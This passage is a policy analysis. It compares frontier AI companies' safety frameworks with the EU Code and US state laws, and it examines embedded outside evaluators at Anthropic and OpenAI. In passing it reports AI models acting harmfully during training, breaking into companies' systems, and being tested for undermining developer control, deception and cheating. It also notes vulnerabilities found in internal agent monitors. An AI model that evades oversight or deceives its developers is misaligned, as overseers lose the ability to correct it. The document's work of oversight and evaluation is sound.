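The law mainly changed which risks OpenAI covers. OpenAI again includes manipulation, a year after it dropped persuasion from its tracked risks, and it has separate tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory.

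The public text falls short of the Code in several places. The Code requires measurable tiers for each compulsory risk, but OpenAI gives none for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing beforehand. The Code also requires a tier that the model has not reached, but in September OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber, in terms that match tier 3 of the May document, which has no tier 4. The document also doesn't say which safeguards each tier would require.

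The Code lets companies publish only a summary, so OpenAI may have supplied these details in the version it gave the AI Office, but readers of the public version can't tell whether it did.

A small difference in wording gives OpenAI some discretion over when a six-monthly report is due. Under the Code, a signatory can skip the report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI's own wording lets it skip the report if the capabilities have not "materially" changed.

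The rules for stopping deployment or development differ most. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and may approve continued development when the risk is within them. The document never defines those levels, and it mainly covers models that OpenAI has already deployed externally. Only the voluntary framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards.

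### Whether legal duties harden promises or reward vague ones

xAI's experience in August 2025 shows why a legal duty could help. The company released a coding model that broke the dishonesty limit in its own six-day-old framework, and faced no penalty for it. SB 53 was not yet in force. Today, a large developer that did the same with a frontier model could have to defend itself in court.

The state laws also make it easier to see when a developer weakens its safety commitments, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The laws apply even to companies that would never have written a framework voluntarily, which matters more than the exact wording of a careful company's policy.

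The opposing argument is that a law against breaking promises makes precise promises risky. Suppose one company pledges not to release a model that scores above 20% on a weapons test, while another pledges to take "appropriate measures" if it finds the risk unacceptable. Both release models that score 25%. The first company has broken the law, and the second probably hasn't, even if its safeguards are worse. Lawyers would therefore advise companies to use the vaguer wording.

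xAI's later conduct fits that prediction. By June 2026 it had removed the numerical limits from its framework. But it had kept them in the edition of December 2025, when SB 53 was already on the books, so fear of the law may not be the reason. The fine is also small enough that a company might worry more about bad publicity, which a broken number would have brought anyway.

OpenAI's two documents suggest a different effect. The attorney general can penalise OpenAI for breaching the framework the company designated under SB 53, but its promise to halt is in the other document. If OpenAI ignored that promise, the state could still argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic also has a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

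The benefit of keeping two documents is that a company can continue to promise more than the law requires. If it had to put every commitment into a single enforceable text, it might delete the most ambitious ones. However, the extra promises remain almost as easy to abandon as before.

A framework can also satisfy the law without being a good safety plan. METR (2025) published a template for companies that need a framework, based mainly on the Code, and warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". CSET judged that the Code's chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, but that practice was weak, so both judgments can be right.

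Vague promises are most worrying under SB 53, which largely requires companies to keep their own commitments. The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories' tiers to be measurable, so vague tiers do not comply. That protection depends on the AI Office having enough staff to read the reports closely and dispute them. The cases it is reportedly preparing concern break-ins, so they may not show whether it will also challenge a company's thresholds.

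New York's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would take a more direct approach by requiring the new state office to set minimum standards for frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A company could then no longer protect itself by promising less in its framework. The office would have to review the standards every year. The bill went to a Senate committee, and if it passes, the office will have until 1 July 2028 to write the first rules.

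## Where the frameworks agree and disagree

New York's pending bill would require a regulator to write minimum standards for safety frameworks. The regulator could borrow much from the companies' existing frameworks. Nearly all the companies test whether their models could help with biological weapons, and promise safeguards before release. They disagree about which other dangers need a threshold, and about what a company must stop doing once a model crosses one.

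### METR's count of common elements

For *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
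| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for holding back a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| A timetable for testing | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company. Canada's Cohere has only four.

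The companies also largely agree on the main threats. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware. Six cover automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation.

The count records only whether a policy contains an element, so a weak version counts as much as a strong one. Amazon promises that its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a critical threshold, while OpenAI sets separate conditions for each danger and level. Both get the same credit for safeguards. Cohere's framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory results, so it has little to do with catastrophes.

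The figure for halting development is also out of date, because three of the eight companies have since rewritten their frameworks. Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause, Google's current version has no explicit duty to halt, and Meta removed the words "stop development" but still makes further work conditional on safeguards. On a strict reading, these changes alone would reduce the count from eight to five.

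### Scores against risk-management criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how good the same twelve companies' frameworks are, as well as what they contain. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the whole process.

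The twelve frameworks scored from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all of them would have scored 52%. The frameworks most often lacked a numerical risk tolerance, capability thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

The second gap is compatible with METR's finding that eight companies had conditions for halting development. A company can promise to halt if its safeguards fall short without saying which test result would show they are inadequate.

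A low score is stronger evidence about a company's framework than about its conduct. A company could raise its score by writing a better framework and then ignoring it, while a very careful company that publishes little would score badly. The standard is also demanding, since older industries had decades of accident data to use in setting numerical limits. The scores are for frameworks from 2025, several of which no longer apply. The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent, but it grades companies' safety work more broadly, not just their frameworks.

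### The main rules side by side

The table compares the current frameworks of Anthropic (version 3.4), OpenAI (version 2) and Google DeepMind (version 3.1) with the EU's Code of Practice, which all three companies have signed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks included | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | The same weapons as Google, cyber attack, manipulation, loss of control, and any others the company finds |
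| Type of threshold | Capability, in one case combined with how people use the system | Capability, at two levels | Capability, at two levels, with earlier alerts | Measurable capability tiers that the company sets, then a judgement about risk |
| What crossing it stops | Nothing automatically; delay depends on competitors | Release until safeguards suffice; at Critical, also development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Release until the remaining risk is acceptable; development needs only adequate security | Development, release and use, if the risk is unacceptable |
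| Internal use | Risk Reports cover the riskiest internal models | High cyber models need safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale use | Extra conditions for high-risk use of models at the research or stealth levels | Same rule as for release |
| Security level | ASL-3; recommends about SL4 to the industry for two thresholds | Its own High standard; no Critical standard yet | 2+ for misuse; 3 or 4 for AI research | No numbered level |
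| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership; the board can reverse it | "The appropriate governance function" | The company; the AI Office can intervene |
| If a rival is less careful | The main duties to delay may not apply | May lower its requirements, if it announces this and stays more protective | May accept more misuse risk, or match the rival's security | No duty to prevent theft if a more capable model is free to download |

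NIST sets no limits of its own, so a developer could copy any of the three company frameworks, or write a much weaker one, and still follow NIST's guidance.

### Where the thresholds differ

The companies agree most closely on known biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all set a threshold for models that help people who lack specialist training or large resources. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives someone with a science education meaningful help with a known threat. But Magic, which makes coding models, describes a model so helpful that a non-expert "can synthesize a viable pandemic agent". A model could cross Anthropic's threshold by significantly improving a novice's chances, long before most novices could succeed.

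OpenAI and Google have cyber thresholds, but Anthropic's current policy has none. When METR compared the frameworks, it still listed cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic covered. Part of the difference may come from how the companies define catastrophe. Anthropic reserves the term for the worst harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would clearly meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but might not meet Anthropic's definition of catastrophe.

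Even so, the omission is hard to defend after 2026, when Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems and the company delayed a model's release by six weeks in November, partly because of hacking. Developers should publish thresholds in advance for dangers serious enough to delay a release.

Google and OpenAI both expect society to provide much of the defence against manipulation, but only Google sets a threshold for the risk. Google's choice is better for prevention, because a company that drops the category has no test result that would prompt it to reconsider. This holds even though manipulation may cause harm slowly enough to justify weaker protection.

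Coverage of nuclear and radiological weapons has also shrunk. Anthropic's thresholds covered them in version 2.2 of its framework but now mention only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological risks but sets no threshold for them. Google's framework and the EU Code still include them.

The most important disagreement is over the rules for development. Google's rules make sense if the danger comes mainly from outsiders, because further training does little harm while the weights are secure and the public has no access. They make less sense if the model itself might act harmfully during training or testing, as OpenAI's models did in July. OpenAI's halt and the Code's broader rule fit that danger better, though they could also delay work to make the model safer.

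### One model under four documents

An invented example shows what these differences would do to a real decision. Suppose a company has a new model with the following abilities:

- It significantly helps people with an undergraduate science degree to make and spread a known biological agent.
- It finds serious flaws in reasonably well-protected software and turns them into working attacks without human help, but usually fails against the best-defended systems.
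- It has raised the pace of the company's AI progress to one and a half times the normal rate.

The company's safeguards against biological misuse are ready and have held up in testing. Its safeguards against hacking won't be ready for another two months. It protects the model weights at about RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3).

Under Anthropic's policy, the model crosses the threshold for non-novel weapons, which calls for ASL-3 protections that the company has in place. Research has sped up, but by less than the doubling that Anthropic's threshold requires, and the policy has no cyber threshold. If the company uses the model widely on sensitive internal work, the model may also cross the threshold for misaligned systems, which obliges Anthropic to describe the risk in its reports. The written thresholds don't prevent release today. Anthropic might well wait anyway, as it did in November, but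 the policy leaves that decision to the company's executives.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model is High in biology. It is also High in cybersecurity, because it can automate finding and exploiting security flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI would have to delay the release until the hacking safeguards were good enough. It would also need safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it at large scale internally.

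The model is probably High in self-improvement too. In Cotra's simple economic model, researchers would have to work four times as fast to raise the overall pace by 50%. A fourfold speedup is more help than most people would get from the capable mid-career assistant in OpenAI's definition of High. But a High rating in this category requires only strong security, so the company could continue development.

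Google's result is harder to predict. The model probably reaches the critical level for weapons, so Google would need a safety case before releasing it. Whether it reaches the critical cyber level depends on how much additional harm Google expects from the attacks, and a small difference in that judgment could decide whether the unfinished hacking safeguards delay the release. Google must also decide whether a 50% faster pace is "substantially" faster. If so, it recommends SL3, which it already has, and requires an acceptable level of risk before the model does further work such as automating AI research.

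The Code requires the company to assess the risks of both hacking and manipulation, though the example doesn't cover manipulation. The company compares the results with its own tiers, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because the hacking safeguards are two months from completion, the company would have difficulty convincing the AI Office that a general release is justified. It might be able to justify giving the model to a few vetted customers.

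| Document | Public release today | Further development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4 | Permitted | Permitted |
| OpenAI 2 | Held until the hacking safeguards suffice | Permitted with strong security |
| Google 3.1 | Held if the model reaches the cyber level, otherwise permitted | Permitted with adequate security |
| EU Code | Held or restricted unless the company can justify the cyber risk | Permitted only if the company finds the risk acceptable |

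Suppose the model could also break into many of the best-defended critical systems. OpenAI would have to rate it Critical and halt development until the company had specified suitable safeguards. Google would very probably find that the model had reached Google's cyber level, but could continue training it. The result under Anthropic's thresholds would not change.

The Code would fill some of the gap for Anthropic. As a signatory, Anthropic has to assess cyber risk before placing a model on the European market, even if its own policy doesn't require it.

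### If every developer relaxes together

All three company frameworks let competitors' behaviour affect how careful the company must be. Such a clause is defensible if only one company uses it, but it causes problems when several do.

Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers a year each try the same four equally capable models. A careless developer's model helps one attacker in ten. The other three have strict safeguards, and each helps one in a hundred. If the models' refusals are independent, about 127 attackers a year get help from at least one model.

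One of the careful developers then decides that its strictness achieves little while the careless model is available. It relaxes its safeguards so that its model helps one attacker in twenty, still half the careless model's rate. That adds about 35 successful attackers. A second developer does the same, adding 34, and a third adds 32. The total is now 228, an increase of 80%. Each company compared its own change only with the situation just before it, so none had to account for the whole increase.

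The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If instead every attacker who can get past a strict model can also get past the careless one, the total is 100 whether or not the others relax, and the argument from marginal risk is correct. The real situation is probably between these two cases, since some jailbreaks work on many models and others on only one.

But relaxing requirements could do harm later even at that extreme. If the careless developer improved until its model helped only one attacker in a hundred, 50 attackers a year would still succeed, compared with ten if the others had stayed strict. OpenAI's clause doesn't specify when the company must restore its old requirements.

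OpenAI must share evidence that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's, but in the example every company that relaxed could do that. Its condition on overall risk is a stronger limit, but a company could still judge 35 extra successes too few to be meaningful, especially if it compares them with a total that earlier relaxations have already raised.

Anthropic relies more on disclosure and on approval by its board and trustees. Even when it uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must acknowledge any significant absolute risk from its models. Google has no comparable procedure.

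A fixed baseline would work better still. All three companies already use one to judge some abilities. Anthropic, for instance, judges abilities related to novel weapons against the best models of 2023. The companies could also judge safeguards against the protection in place on a stated date. In the example, the third developer would then have to consider all 101 or so additional successes, including those its competitors had caused. This would stop the other developers from treating each drop in protection as normal, though it would not restrain the careless one.

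Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors could raise standards, but it applies only if every competitor with highly capable models can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of showing this, there is a 41% chance that the commitment applies. With eight competitors, the chance is 17%.

### Self-assessment and outside evaluators

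At all three companies, executives make the final decision, based mostly on tests that their own staff designed and ran. OpenAI describes outside testing as a protection against "self-confirmation", but its framework commits it to such testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Google has similar discretion under its own framework. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its main procedures, but the check does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

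Outsiders find things that companies miss. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents internally and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR said the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

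Testing a finished model also misses many risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an evaluator who sees only the model cannot check these. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

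Anthropic announced such an arrangement on 15 October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has employee-like access and will publish its own assessments. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues.

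Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Those terms are good as written, but METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, published three weeks later, was heavily redacted, which shows how much a company can still withhold. METR had started that work in August, so the October terms may not have covered all of it. The effort was also modest, at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny.

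OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far |
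| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the limits on its access. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They can see the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, records of earlier runs and safety-case documents. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment for the pilot and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

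OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". This category is much broader than Anthropic's, since nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. Transluce can say whether the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions.

It also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seriously limits prevention, because the public could learn of a danger in such a model only after its release. But the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, so the private version may do more good than the published one.

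Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months and that Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Another restriction limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the rule, which allows it to publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo cannot verify this from the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake, but it also lets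 the company keep an accurate account out of the report.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September, which was to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce's description of its own terms supports that criticism. OpenAI may widen the access later, and Transluce expects a more thorough assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

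Some critics doubt that even full access would be enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

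A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports, which answers part of the complaint. Anthropic's policy also bars formal reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, live with or are in a relationship with anyone there, though it does not bar friends. The objection about authority still stands, because METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot end its supervision by cancelling an agreement.

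Nobody has settled who should pay for this work either. METR and Transluce avoid one conflict of interest by refusing payment from AI developers, but that makes it harder to hire enough people. Anthropic has instead partnered with the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which could fund far more testing than a nonprofit can manage. However, Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

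Money and access would not guarantee good evaluations. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's results, which is difficult when the evidence stays inside one company.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators' work may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that developers state their safety claims and let evaluators try to disprove them. A company could go further and agree not to release a model while an evaluator's serious objection is unanswered. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a rule, so an evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous can warn the company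 but cannot delay the release.
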